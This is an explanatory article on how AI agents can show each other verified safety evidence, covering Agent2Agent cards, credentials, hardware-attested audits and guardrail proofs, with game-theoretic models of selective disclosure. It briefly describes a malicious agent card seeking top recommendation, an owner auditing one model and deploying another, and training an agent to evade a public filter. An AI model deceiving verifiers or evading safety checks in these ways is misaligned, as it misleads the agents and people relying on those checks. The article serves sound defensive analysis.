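# Selective disclosure of verified safety evidence between AI agents

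## What verified safety evidence can one AI agent show another?

AI agents are programs that plan, use software tools and act for a person or company with little supervision. Most are now built on large language models, and more and more of them deal with agents that belong to someone else. An agent may hold evidence about its own safety, such as a signed test result, and can usually show the other agent all of it, part of it or none. Selective disclosure means showing part and withholding the rest. Economists study the same choice in disclosure games, a branch of game theory that covers what one party should conclude when another stays silent about something it could have proved.

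Suppose a hotel chain's agent needs help moving guests whose bookings fell through, and a rebooking agent from another company asks for the contract. The work requires guest records, and the hotel's agent can share all of them, a few, or none. It cannot observe how likely the rebooking agent is to leak the records or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, but the right choice depends on this. The rebooking agent is the *sender* because it holds the evidence about itself and decides what to show. The hotel's agent is the *receiver*, which examines what it is shown and decides how far to trust the sender. The sender's *safety level* is how safe it actually is, which game theorists call the sender's type.

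The rebooking agent could write that it is safe. That message takes no effort to send and the receiver cannot check it, so a careless agent can send the same one. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*. *Verifiable evidence* can be withheld but not faked, so its content is true. Real evidence only approximates this, and its usefulness depends heavily on what the true statement is about.

### Agent cards

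If both companies use the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that Google released in April 2025, the hotel's agent can start with the other side's *agent card*, a short machine-readable file at a fixed web address. In version 1.0 of the protocol, the card has 14 fields, eight of them mandatory, for things like the agent's name, its skills and the data formats it accepts. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists all 14, and none is meant for safety tests.

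A provider can still type a score into the free-text description, but the score there is only an unverified claim. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. One of them advertised 94.7% accuracy and said its agent should be the top recommendation for certain cryptocurrency questions. Two human annotators agreed that this card was malicious, and after discussion they rated another 27 suspicious.

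The card can carry a digital signature, which ties its contents to a cryptographic key. The protocol added signatures in version 0.3 and specified how to produce and check them in version 1.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which still advises treating the card as untrusted input. Signing a card and checking a signature are both optional. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that in AG2, a framework for building agents, a developer has to switch on each one separately. Checking a signature lets the receiver detect whether someone swapped or altered the card on the way, but not whether the publisher's claims are true.

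### Credentials from a third party

A *verifiable credential* is a statement about an agent signed by another party, the issuer. The agent (the holder) stores it, and anyone able to check the signature can act as verifier. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which each agent keeps its credentials in a digital wallet and has an identifier whose public keys are on a shared ledger. At the start of a dialogue, before turning to their task, both agents prove that they control their identifiers and present credentials to each other.

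In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the issuer runs a standard benchmark on the agent and writes the result into the credential. The paper's example credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of agent capabilities, along with the benchmark's version and a link to the full report. It also lists four sub-scores, which range from 0.68 for operating a computer system to 0.89 for lateral thinking. These are capability scores, but a safety score would fit the same format.

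Presentation begins when the receiver sends a random number that it has never used before. The sender combines this number with the credentials it has chosen, signs the package and sends it back. The receiver looks up the sender's public key and checks the signature and the number, which rules out a replay of an older exchange. It then checks that each credential comes from an issuer on the receiver's list of trusted issuers, carries that issuer's valid signature, is about this sender and not another agent, and has not expired.

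After these checks, the receiver knows that a particular issuer vouched for a particular result. The receiver still has to decide whether to trust the issuer, which is a pressing concern in the Rodriguez Garzon prototype because the issuer is an agent inside the sender's own organisation. The result can also become outdated. Xu and colleagues point out that credentials are static while an agent's state keeps changing, so they add a live check in which the agent has to complete a small task with named tools. This is useful for confirming that the agent is running and working, but an unsafe agent would pass as easily as a safe one. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

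Newer formats let the sender hide individual fields. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed an agent card in which the issuer replaces a field with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the field's content and a random string, and signs the card with the hashes in it. To reveal a field, the agent sends the content and the random string, and the receiver recomputes the hash and checks it against the one on the card. The purpose is privacy, since a full list of capabilities would help attackers. The draft was never a standard, and it has expired and been replaced by a successor.

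When a sender hides a field, the field's hash stays in the signed card, so the receiver can tell that something was withheld but not what it was. If the sender keeps a whole credential in its wallet, the receiver sees no trace of it.

### Tests and filters in protected hardware

A receiver that does not trust the issuer might prefer to trust a machine. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that keeps the data inside it hidden and can prove which code it ran. The proof is an *attestation*, a statement signed with a key that never leaves the hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a safety test when the model's owner will not hand over the model and the auditor will not hand over the questions:

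1. The TEE starts from a publicly known software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement covering both, so each party can check what it is dealing with before it uploads anything.
2. The owner uploads the encrypted model. The auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test and outputs a single aggregate result.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that links fingerprints of the model and the test to this result, and the attestation goes into a public log.
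5. Later, when a user sends a question, another TEE loads the model, compares its fingerprint with the log and stops if they differ. The user gets the answer with an attestation that it came from the audited model.

The last step is the clever one, because without it an owner could have a cautious model tested and then deploy a different one.

The prototype was slow and expensive to run. Producing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost 5.80 dollars in the TEE, 2.61 dollars on ordinary processor cores and 0.12 dollars on a graphics chip, which a developer would normally use. The TEE was 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary cores and about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. Most of the gap is due to the TEE's lack of a graphics chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times once the TEE can include one.

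The attested result also applies only to the model version and conditions tested. The prototype tested a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts per benchmark. The model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases on one of these benchmarks. Compression can change results. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though the uncompressed one also ran with a different context size. The protocol still allows an owner to have the compressed version audited and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first derives from the second. The receiver has to decide whether the two versions are similar enough for the audit result to be useful.

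It also has to trust the maker of the hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement while revealing nothing else, would remove that need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described early work on using such proofs to verify claimed properties of a system privately and to confirm that the model in use is the one an auditor examined. Schnabl and colleagues said the cryptographic approach is orders of magnitude slower than their own.

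*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a guardrail ran before each answer went out, whereas a test result covers past behavior. A guardrail is a filter that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Its code is public and sits in the TEE, and the developer loads the private agent behind it. When a user asks for proof, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the guardrail code together with a fingerprint of the question and the answer. The user recomputes both fingerprints to check that they match. In simulated attacks, the method detected every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer. Responses took 34% longer on average, and the rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one.

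Proof that a filter ran does not show that it worked. The content filter in these experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material, so nearly half would have gone through with a valid proof attached. A malicious developer can also study the public code and train an agent to evade the filter. The filter model ran on an outside service that the TEE called, so the receiver has to trust that service as well. Jin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and write that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

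### Who decides what to show

In the credential designs, the agent holds the credentials and decides what to disclose. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues left the procedure to the language model, with instructions in plain English, which did not always work reliably. But an agent can only present what somebody has put in its wallet. The company that operates the agent may prefer to leave out a poor result, and the developer of the underlying model may hold test results that the operator has never seen.

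The safety evidence for an agent can be scattered among several parties. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer configures the finished agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into the system, but published neither the methods nor the results. The theory of disclosure games simplifies by treating agent, operator and developer as one sender with one interest, but an agent may sometimes be silent because its operator gave it no evidence to disclose.

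Nothing in these systems forces an agent to present its evidence. Credentials leave the wallet on demand, and in the guardrail demonstration the user has to ask for the proof in the chat. A receiver can refuse to deal with anyone who presents nothing, as the agents in the Rodriguez Garzon prototype do, but it can hardly demand a test result that it does not know exists. Attestable Audits come closest to an exception because the result goes into a public log, but the owner still decides beforehand whether to submit the model.

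### How much evidence is public

AI agents could show each other little verified safety evidence, at least at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues searched for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used agents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This is a serious gap, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and instructions as well as its underlying model. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Some developers do publish other test results, with capability benchmarks available for nine of the 30 agents.

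Publishing a claim does not make it checkable, either. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that an outsider could verify 21% of them from the information released with them. The usual obstacles were vague wording, incomplete test descriptions and no access to the test setting. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, applied a more lenient scale to 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports and rated 38.1% well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. The difference between the two studies' percentages means little because they used different scales, but in both, most public safety claims were closer to unverifiable assertions than to evidence.

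Safety evidence may exist that the Index did not find. The Index used public sources, and its entries distinguish "None found" from "None", which means a confirmed absence. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries; 23% responded in some form, and only four provided substantive comments. An outsider cannot tell whether a developer without a published safety test ran no test, ran one and disliked the result, or passed one easily and did not publish the report.

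### Five grades and a silent sender

We can work out how a receiver should interpret silence by putting numbers on the hotel example. Suppose the sender knows its own safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The receiver starts out considering all five grades equally likely, so the average is 3. After seeing what the sender shows, the receiver estimates the grade, and the sender's payoff equals that estimate, whatever its true grade. This represents a rebooking agent that gets more guest records the safer it looks. The receiver only wants to be accurate, and if its loss is the square of its error, its best estimate is the average grade given everything it has seen.

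With cheap talk, if the receiver believed every claim, all senders would claim a 5, including those with a 1. All claims in use must lead to the same estimate, because otherwise every sender would switch to the one with the highest estimate. That single estimate must be the overall average, 3, which the receiver would have reached without hearing any claim. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by deviating and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies.

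Now give every sender a certificate of its exact grade, which it can show for free or keep back, and let the receiver know that every sender has one. A sender that shows its certificate gets its true grade. For a silent sender the receiver needs Bayes' rule, which weighs each grade by how often senders with that grade stay silent:

$$P(\text{grade } g \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{h=1}^{5} P(\text{silence} \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

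Suppose grades 4 and 5 show their certificates and grades 1, 2 and 3 do not. The probability of silence is then 3/5, each of the three silent grades has probability (1/5)/(3/5) = 1/3, and the estimate for a silent sender is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. If grade 3 stayed silent only half the time, the probabilities would be 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the estimate would be 1.8. If no sender ever stayed silent, the denominator would be zero and the rule could not be applied, which is why the definition of equilibrium includes the words "wherever that rule applies".

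The pattern with three silent grades is not an equilibrium. A sender with grade 3 gets 2 by staying silent and 3 by showing its certificate, so it will show the certificate. That lowers the estimate for everyone still silent, which starts the chain of reasoning that game theorists call *unraveling*.

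## When does the option to disclose push every agent to disclose?

Unraveling starts when no sender has shown a certificate and the receiver rates everyone at the overall average, 3. In each round, senders with grades above the receiver's estimate for silent senders show their certificates, and the estimate drops.

| Grades still silent | Estimate for a silent sender | Who gains by showing a certificate |
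|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

At the end, only senders with the worst grade, 1, are silent, so the receiver rates silence at 1. These senders get the same estimate whether or not they show their certificates. The receiver therefore learns every grade, even though no rule requires senders to show their certificates.

Senders as a group gain nothing from this. Compared with universal silence, grades 4 and 5 are 1 and 2 points better off, grades 1 and 2 are 2 points and 1 point worse off, and the average estimate is still 3. It has to be, because estimates that follow Bayes' rule are right on average. This fact gives a shorter proof that does not go round by round. Write $x$ for a sender's grade and $e(x)$ for the estimate it ends up with in equilibrium:

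$$e(x) \ge x \ \text{ for every } x \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[e(x)] = \mathbb{E}[x] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e(x) = x \ \text{ for every } x$$

The inequality holds because any sender can show its certificate and get its grade, $x$. If one sender got more than its grade, another would have to get less than its own to keep the average payoff equal to the average grade, and the second sender would show its certificate instead.

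This is essentially the proof in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Milgrom's sender is a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. The buyer can buy any quantity, and the salesman's commission grows with it. One possible outcome is that the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing, since neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom rejected this outcome because it requires the buyer to disregard precise information that bears on the purchase. If the buyer has to act sensibly after every possible report, the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium. The buyer shows "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

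Unraveling also applies when senders are vague without lying. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose closed box holds anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may label it "at least six apples". A buyer should read this as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who sees no label should expect an empty box.

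Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so neither competition nor reputation forces the seller to disclose. The buyer also needs no past experience of whether labels match contents, because the buyer reasons entirely from the seller's motive. Grossman generalised a result on takeover bids that he and Oliver Hart had published in 1980. The practical question was whether the law should compel disclosure or only forbid lying, and in this model a ban on lying is enough.

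Competition between senders can help a less suspicious receiver. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when competition can replace scepticism, which depends on how far the parties' interests conflict. Suppose a rival for the hotel contract also holds the rebooking agent's certificate, and the hotel's agent naively assumes a grade of 3 if neither shows it. The rebooking agent will show the certificate if the true grade is 4, and the rival will show it if the grade is 2. One of them always gains by correcting a wrong estimate. A partner who shared the rebooking agent's fee would not help, because both would keep quiet about a 2.

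### What the argument needs

Most of the agents in the AI Agent Index had no published internal safety results, so developers of AI agents do not behave as the five-grade example predicts. At least one of the assumptions behind unraveling must fail for them, and each assumption supports a different step in the argument.

- *Nobody can fake the evidence.* This is why the receiver's estimate after seeing a certificate equals the true grade. If a sender with grade 1 could show a 5, certificates would be cheap talk and every estimate would return to 3.
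- *The receiver knows that every sender has evidence.* This lets the receiver treat silence as a choice. Otherwise a silent sender might be a good one with nothing to show.
- *Showing the evidence is free.* Each round compares a certificate with silence, and the gain shrinks towards the bottom. Grade 5 gains 2 points by leaving the silent group and grade 2 gains only half a point, so even a modest cost stops the chain before it reaches the end.
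- *Every sender wants a higher estimate, and the receiver knows it.* This tells the receiver in which direction to be suspicious.
- *The receiver responds to small differences.* The best sender in any silent group has to gain something by leaving it.
- *The receiver draws the right inference.* The estimate for silence has to fall after each departure. If the receiver kept rating silence at 3, grades 1 and 2 would stay silent and do well out of it.

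Milgrom pointed out that the assumption about known evidence is strong, because it requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the product data. Agent credentials only partly meet this requirement. A receiver can detect when the sender hides a field in a credential, but not when it withholds a whole credential.

Grossman also considered quality that a seller cannot prove. A doctor cannot prove that they are the best ulcer specialist in the world, but patients can see later whether the ulcer came back. The seller can then offer a warranty that pays the buyer in full if things go wrong, which costs a bad seller more than a good one. In Grossman's model, buyers treat any smaller warranty as a sign of hidden low quality, so sellers of every quality offer the full one and buyers no longer need to know the seller's quality. An operator with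 no verifiable safety evidence could in principle do the same by accepting full liability for leaked guest records. However, the hotel would have to notice the leak and be able to trace it, and must not have caused it through its own carelessness.

### A receiver that can only accept or refuse

So far the receiver has adjusted its trust to every small change in its estimate, but many decisions are coarser. Suppose the hotel's agent gives the rebooking agent the contract if the sender's expected safety score is at least $t = 0.6$, and refuses it otherwise. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sender benefits from getting the contract, but not from exceeding the threshold by a wider margin. With no evidence, the expected score is 0.5, so the receiver refuses every sender.

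If senders can prove any true statement about their scores, every sender with a score of 0.2 or more could prove "my score is at least 0.2" and say nothing else. Scores in this group are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, so they average 0.6, and the receiver accepts the whole group. Half of these senders score below 0.6, and the receiver would have refused them if it had known their exact scores.

The same arithmetic works for any threshold from 0.5 to 1. The lowest bound $c$ that still gets the whole group in satisfies

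$$\frac{c + 1}{2} = t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 2t - 1$$

A higher threshold raises the bound, but the accepted senders always extend as far below the threshold as above it. With $t = 0.9$, the bound is 0.8, and half of the accepted senders are still below the threshold.

Unraveling would start with the best senders leaving the group, but here they have no reason to leave. A sender with a score of 0.95 already has the contract, and proving its exact score would gain it nothing more. Its presence keeps the group's average high enough for the receiver to accept the weaker senders too. Senders below 0.2 want to join, but they cannot truthfully prove the statement. A weaker statement would not help them, because if every sender from 0.1 upwards proved "at least 0.1", the average would be 0.55 and the receiver would refuse.

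A zero-knowledge proof that a score is at least some bound is this kind of message. An issuer signs a credential containing the score, and the sender proves only that the signed score is at least 0.2. The proof is sound, but the receiver can't tell a 0.25 from a 0.95. The problem arises because the sender picks the bound. Hiding the exact score is harmless in itself, since a proof of "at least 0.6" also hides it and still gives the receiver all the information it needs for its decision.

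The same game has a second equilibrium, in which the receiver reads a vague proof as Grossman's buyer reads the apple label, assuming the lowest value it allows. It takes "at least 0.2" to mean exactly 0.2 and refuses. Senders with 0.6 or more then prove their exact scores and get the contract. The others can't get it, because any true statement they make allows a score below 0.6. The receiver's suspicion of vague proofs is justified, because when the good senders all prove their exact scores, only senders below the threshold have a reason to offer a vaguer proof.

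Between these two lies a whole range of equilibria, one for every bound from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the receiver's gain from accepting a sender is that sender's score minus 0.6, and its gain from refusing is zero:

| Bound that senders prove | Average score of the group | Share of all senders accepted | Accepted senders below 0.6 | Receiver's average gain per sender it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
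| 0.3 | 0.65 | 70% | 43% | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 60% | 33% | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 20% | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 40% | 0% | 0.080 |

At a bound of 0.2, the receiver gains nothing on average, the same as if it had refused everyone. The senders get all the benefit of the evidence without making any false statements.

### Which outcomes are possible

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a receiver with finitely many options. In every equilibrium, each sender does at least as well as it would by proving everything, and each option is the receiver's best choice, on average, for the senders who end up with it. Conversely, any outcome that meets both conditions and gives each type of sender one option for certain is an equilibrium outcome. The equilibrium holds because the receiver attributes any unexpected message to whichever sender it would treat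 worst among those able to send it.

In the accept-or-refuse game, the equilibrium conditions are that everyone above 0.6 gets the contract and that the accepted senders average at least 0.6. Neither condition requires every accepted sender to be safer than every refused one. Senders could in principle prove "my score is either below 0.15 or at least 0.6". That group averages just over 0.6, so there is an equilibrium in which the receiver accepts agents with scores below 0.15 and refuses an agent with 0.5. Agents seem unlikely to settle on this equilibrium, but it shows how little the two conditions rule out.

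Titova and Zhang also compared these equilibria with what a sender could achieve by committing to a disclosure rule before learning its own score. With two options and a continuous range of scores, commitment doesn't help the sender, although it does in many other settings by holding the sender to a rule it would later want to break. At $t = 0.6$, no rule can get more than 80% of senders accepted, and the "at least 0.2" equilibrium already achieves that.

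Coarse evidence changes this, as a well-known example about a prosecutor shows. A judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who could commit to a rule in advance would get 60% of defendants convicted, by having all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent produce the same incriminating signal. This fails if the prosecutor sees the truth first and then chooses what to prove, because the rule requires a less incriminating signal for the other innocent defendants, and the prosecutor would never choose to send it. The prosecutor would want the incriminating signal for every innocent defendant, the judge would see that it had become worthless, and only the guilty 30% would be convicted.

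A pass-or-fail safety certificate resembles the prosecutor's evidence. If too few agents pass for the receiver to accept a random one, those that fail cannot be mistaken for those that pass. With a finely graded score, weaker agents can more easily be mistaken for stronger ones. Titova and Zhang proved that as each individual score becomes less likely, senders can get arbitrarily close to the result they would achieve with full commitment. More detailed testing can therefore leave the receiver worse off if the sender can report the result as vaguely as it likes.

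A receiver usually benefits from having more options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with a buyer who can take nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. In hotel terms, the receiver shares some guest records if the sender's expected score is at least 0.5, all of them if it is at least 0.75, and none otherwise. Partial access is worth half as much to the sender as full access. In the equilibrium that is best for senders on average, agents scoring below 0.25 get nothing, those from about 0.31 to 0.69 get partial access, and those above 0.69 or between 0.25 and 0.31 get full access. An agent with 0.3 gets more than an agent with 0.5 because the top scorers raise the full-access group's average enough to include a few weak agents and still reach 0.75.

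If partial access is worth 0.6 of full access, the senders' ideal plan puts everyone with a score from about 0.17 to 0.83 in the partial group. That plan fails as an equilibrium because a sender with 0.8 can prove its exact score and get full access. The senders' best equilibrium plan ends the partial group at 0.75. Good senders who are given partial access can therefore gain from full disclosure, an incentive that is absent when the only options are to accept or refuse.

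The two conditions also show how Grossman and Milgrom's result returns as the number of options grows. A sender will not accept a level of access below the one its true score would earn, so nobody in a group scores above the ceiling for that group's level. The group's average must also reach the level's floor, so it is at most one step below the ceiling. With ten equal steps, that gap is at most 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the accepted group in the accept-or-refuse example. A group may still include very unsafe agents, but only a few.

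Senders may stay silent even when the receiver has unlimited flexibility, if they gain nothing by revealing themselves. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, studied cases such as a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to them. A buyer who proves a value of 80 dollars is charged 80 dollars and keeps no benefit. No buyer has a reason to break away from a group, so many kinds of groups survive. Under some further conditions, almost any pair of average payoffs that a designed release of information could produce can also arise in an equilibrium of the disclosure game. In their insurance application, letting people show genetic test results to an insurer may leave them better or worse off than a ban would, depending on which equilibrium follows.

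Safety evidence is usually closer to Milgrom's case, because a safer agent normally wants others to know how safe it is. It is closer to the buyer's case when the evidence would also reveal how much the agent is willing to pay or concede.

### Which outcome to expect

Game theorists' standard tests for discarding implausible equilibria are little help here. Shishkin and colleagues studied equilibria in which each sender in effect recommends one of the receiver's options. They found that all of these equilibria, from the worst for senders to the best, pass the standard tests they considered.

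*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) proposes a test that an equilibrium fails if some group of senders could announce a joint change of message that benefits every member, when only they are able and willing to join and the receiver correctly understands who they are. In one example, each sender has high or low quality and a second characteristic, A or B, that it would rather keep private. All four combinations are equally likely. Each sender gets a payoff of about 0.71 if everyone stays silent. A high-quality sender gets 1 by proving only its quality and −1 by proving both characteristics. Full silence and full disclosure are both equilibria if the receiver is suspicious enough of partial disclosure. Both fail the test because the high-quality senders can jointly prove their quality and keep the second characteristic private. It seems sensible to predict that an agent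 with a good safety score and a private list of tools would likewise prove the score and withhold the list.

In the accept-or-refuse game, the test rules out neither the "at least 0.2" equilibrium nor full disclosure, because no group of senders could profitably leave either one. In both, senders with 0.6 or more already have the contract, so no joint change can benefit them. The senders without it all score below 0.6, so any group of them also averages below 0.6. Gieczewski and Titova prove that the prediction is essentially unique under certain conditions, but one condition is that different groups earn different payoffs, and a receiver with two options cannot provide enough different payoffs.

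A slight preference for candour would break the equilibrium that lets unsafe agents in. Suppose a sender shows its exact score whenever doing so leaves it no worse off, an idea that Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry used in earlier work on evidence. Senders scoring above 0.6 then leave the "at least 0.2" group. Those who remain average 0.4, so the receiver refuses them. The equilibrium therefore depends on safe agents being content to disclose less than they could, which they may well be if an exact score reveals something useful to a competitor or an attacker.

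The receiver can make that reticence harmless by announcing that it accepts only proofs of "at least 0.6". Senders above the threshold lose nothing by complying, since their exact scores stay private. Once they comply, weaker proofs come only from senders below the threshold, so the receiver should refuse them. The announcement is credible even in the worst case, where every sender from 0.2 upwards ignores it and keeps proving "at least 0.2". The receiver would gain nothing on average by accepting these senders, so it could refuse them all without losing anything on average.

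## What if the evidence may not exist, or costs something to show?

Suppose only half of the senders in each grade have a certificate, and the receiver cannot tell which half. Unraveling starts as before, and certificate holders in grades 4 and 5 show theirs. But the other 4s and 5s have nothing to show and stay silent, so the receiver's estimate of a silent sender's grade falls only from 3 to 2.63. Certificate holders in grade 3 disclose next, which lowers the estimate to 2.57. Unraveling stops there because a sender with a certificate for grade 2 does better by staying silent.

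*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) used this idea to explain why managers withhold earnings forecasts. Releasing a forecast would move the share price without affecting future earnings, and investors don't know whether a silent manager has one. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) analysed the resulting equilibrium, in which managers disclose only part of what they know. The receiver's doubt about whether the sender has any evidence is called *evidence uncertainty*.

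### Where the silence stops

Suppose scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each sender has evidence with probability $p$, regardless of its score. A sender without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Let $v$ be the receiver's estimate of a silent sender's score. A sender with evidence shows it only if its score is above $v$.

The silent group then has two parts. A share $1-p$ of all senders have no evidence, and their scores average 1/2. A share $pv$ have evidence and hide it, and their scores average $v/2$. The estimate has to equal the average of this mixture:

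$$v = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + pv\cdot\frac{v}{2}}{(1-p) + pv}$$

Multiplying out gives $pv^2 + 2(1-p)v - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$v = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

The share of all senders that stay silent works out to $\sqrt{1-p}$, and the share of silent senders that are hiding something is $1-\sqrt{1-p}$.

| Chance $p$ that a sender has evidence | Cut-off $v$ | Senders that stay silent | Silent senders that are hiding a result | Average gain from hiding | Average loss from having no evidence |
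|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The last two columns compare the receiver's estimate with the senders' true scores. The winners are unsafe agents with evidence. At $p = 0.5$, an agent that scored 0.1 and hides the result gets an estimate of 0.41. A safe agent that nobody has tested gets the same 0.41, even if it would have scored 0.9. (An unsafe agent without evidence also benefits, but only by luck.)

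For scores with any distribution function $F$ and mean $\mu$, the cut-off satisfies

$$(1-p)(\mu - v) = p\int_0^v F(x)\,dx$$

The left side is the total loss of the senders without evidence, and the right side is the total gain of the senders that hide it. The two are equal because the receiver's estimates are right on average. As $v$ rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so there is only one cut-off.

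When more agents have evidence, agents gain less by hiding bad results, but those that still have no evidence are rated lower. At $p = 0.99$, the receiver rates an agent without evidence at 0.09, although such agents average 0.5. This is reasonable, since nine out of ten silent senders are hiding a bad result, but a small operator that hasn't tested its agent yet gets the same low rating.

Such an operator would like to prove that it has no results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assumed that a firm could not hire an independent auditor to certify such a claim, because the auditor cannot discover what the firm knows, whereas a state can compel testimony under oath. An auditor of an AI agent would have to rule out unpublished tests by both the operator and the developer of the underlying model, which seems harder than measuring the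 agent's score.

A hidden result can still come out later. Jung and Kwon pointed out that if investors learn bad news from elsewhere, a manager may respond with information showing that things are not as bad as feared, which reveals that the manager had been withholding it. In the example with $p = 0.5$, an agent with a score of 0.35 is silent at first. If an incident then convinces the receiver that the agent's score is below 0.5, the cut-off halves to 0.21 and the agent discloses its 0.35. The receiver can tell from the date on the certificate that the agent had been withholding the result.

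### When showing the evidence costs something

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 explained silence differently. In their models, every sender has evidence and the receiver knows this, but disclosure costs the sender an amount $c$. This cost may be the expense of making the evidence credible, or the harm from competitors or regulators seeing it too.

A sender with score $x$ gets $x - c$ by disclosing. At the cut-off $t$, a sender is indifferent between disclosing and joining the silent group. With evenly spread scores that group averages $t/2$, so

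$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad t = 2c$$

If $c = 0.1$, senders below 0.2 stay silent and the receiver rates them at 0.1. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Safe agents are not mistaken for unsafe ones here, but disclosing reduces their payoff by $c$. With $c = 0.25$, senders with scores above 0.5 disclose. If disclosure were impossible, every sender would get 0.5. A sender with a score of 0.6 now discloses and keeps 0.35, which is less than 0.5 but more than the 0.25 it would get by staying silent. Only senders above 0.75 do better than they would if nobody could disclose. Disclosure costs also lower the average payoff, whereas evidence uncertainty moves payoffs from some senders to others and leaves the average at 0.5.

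The same amount of silence can therefore mean different things. In the AI Agent Index, the developers of 25 of the 30 agents (83%) had published no internal safety results. In the worked example, evidence uncertainty would produce that much silence if $p$ were about 0.31. Around nine of the 30 would then have results, of which five would show them and four would hide them, and the other 21 would have none. Disclosure costs would produce the same silence if $c$ were about 0.42, but all 25 silent developers would then have results. The receiver's estimate of a silent developer's safety would be 0.45 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. These numbers are only illustrations, because real safety levels needn't be evenly spread, but they show that a receiver can't work out how many developers are hiding results by counting the silent ones.

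Changing the stakes would help separate the explanations. Suppose the guest records become twice as valuable to the rebooking agent while the cost of disclosure stays at 0.1. If agents are silent because of that cost, the silent share falls from 20% to 10%, since the cost has halved relative to the stakes. If they are silent because of uncertainty about whether evidence exists, the share doesn't change, since higher stakes don't create any certificates.

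### One theory for both kinds of silence

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat missing evidence as having an infinite disclosure cost. Each sender draws a private disclosure cost, which may be related to its score, and discloses if its score minus that cost is at least the score the receiver would estimate if it stayed silent. If the cost is always the same, this is the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If the cost is zero with probability $p$ and infinite otherwise, it is the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon.

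The theory also covers mixtures. If a share $p$ of senders have evidence and showing it costs $c$, the cut-off $t$ for evenly spread scores solves

$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - t + c\right) = p\left(\tfrac{t^2}{2} - ct\right)$$

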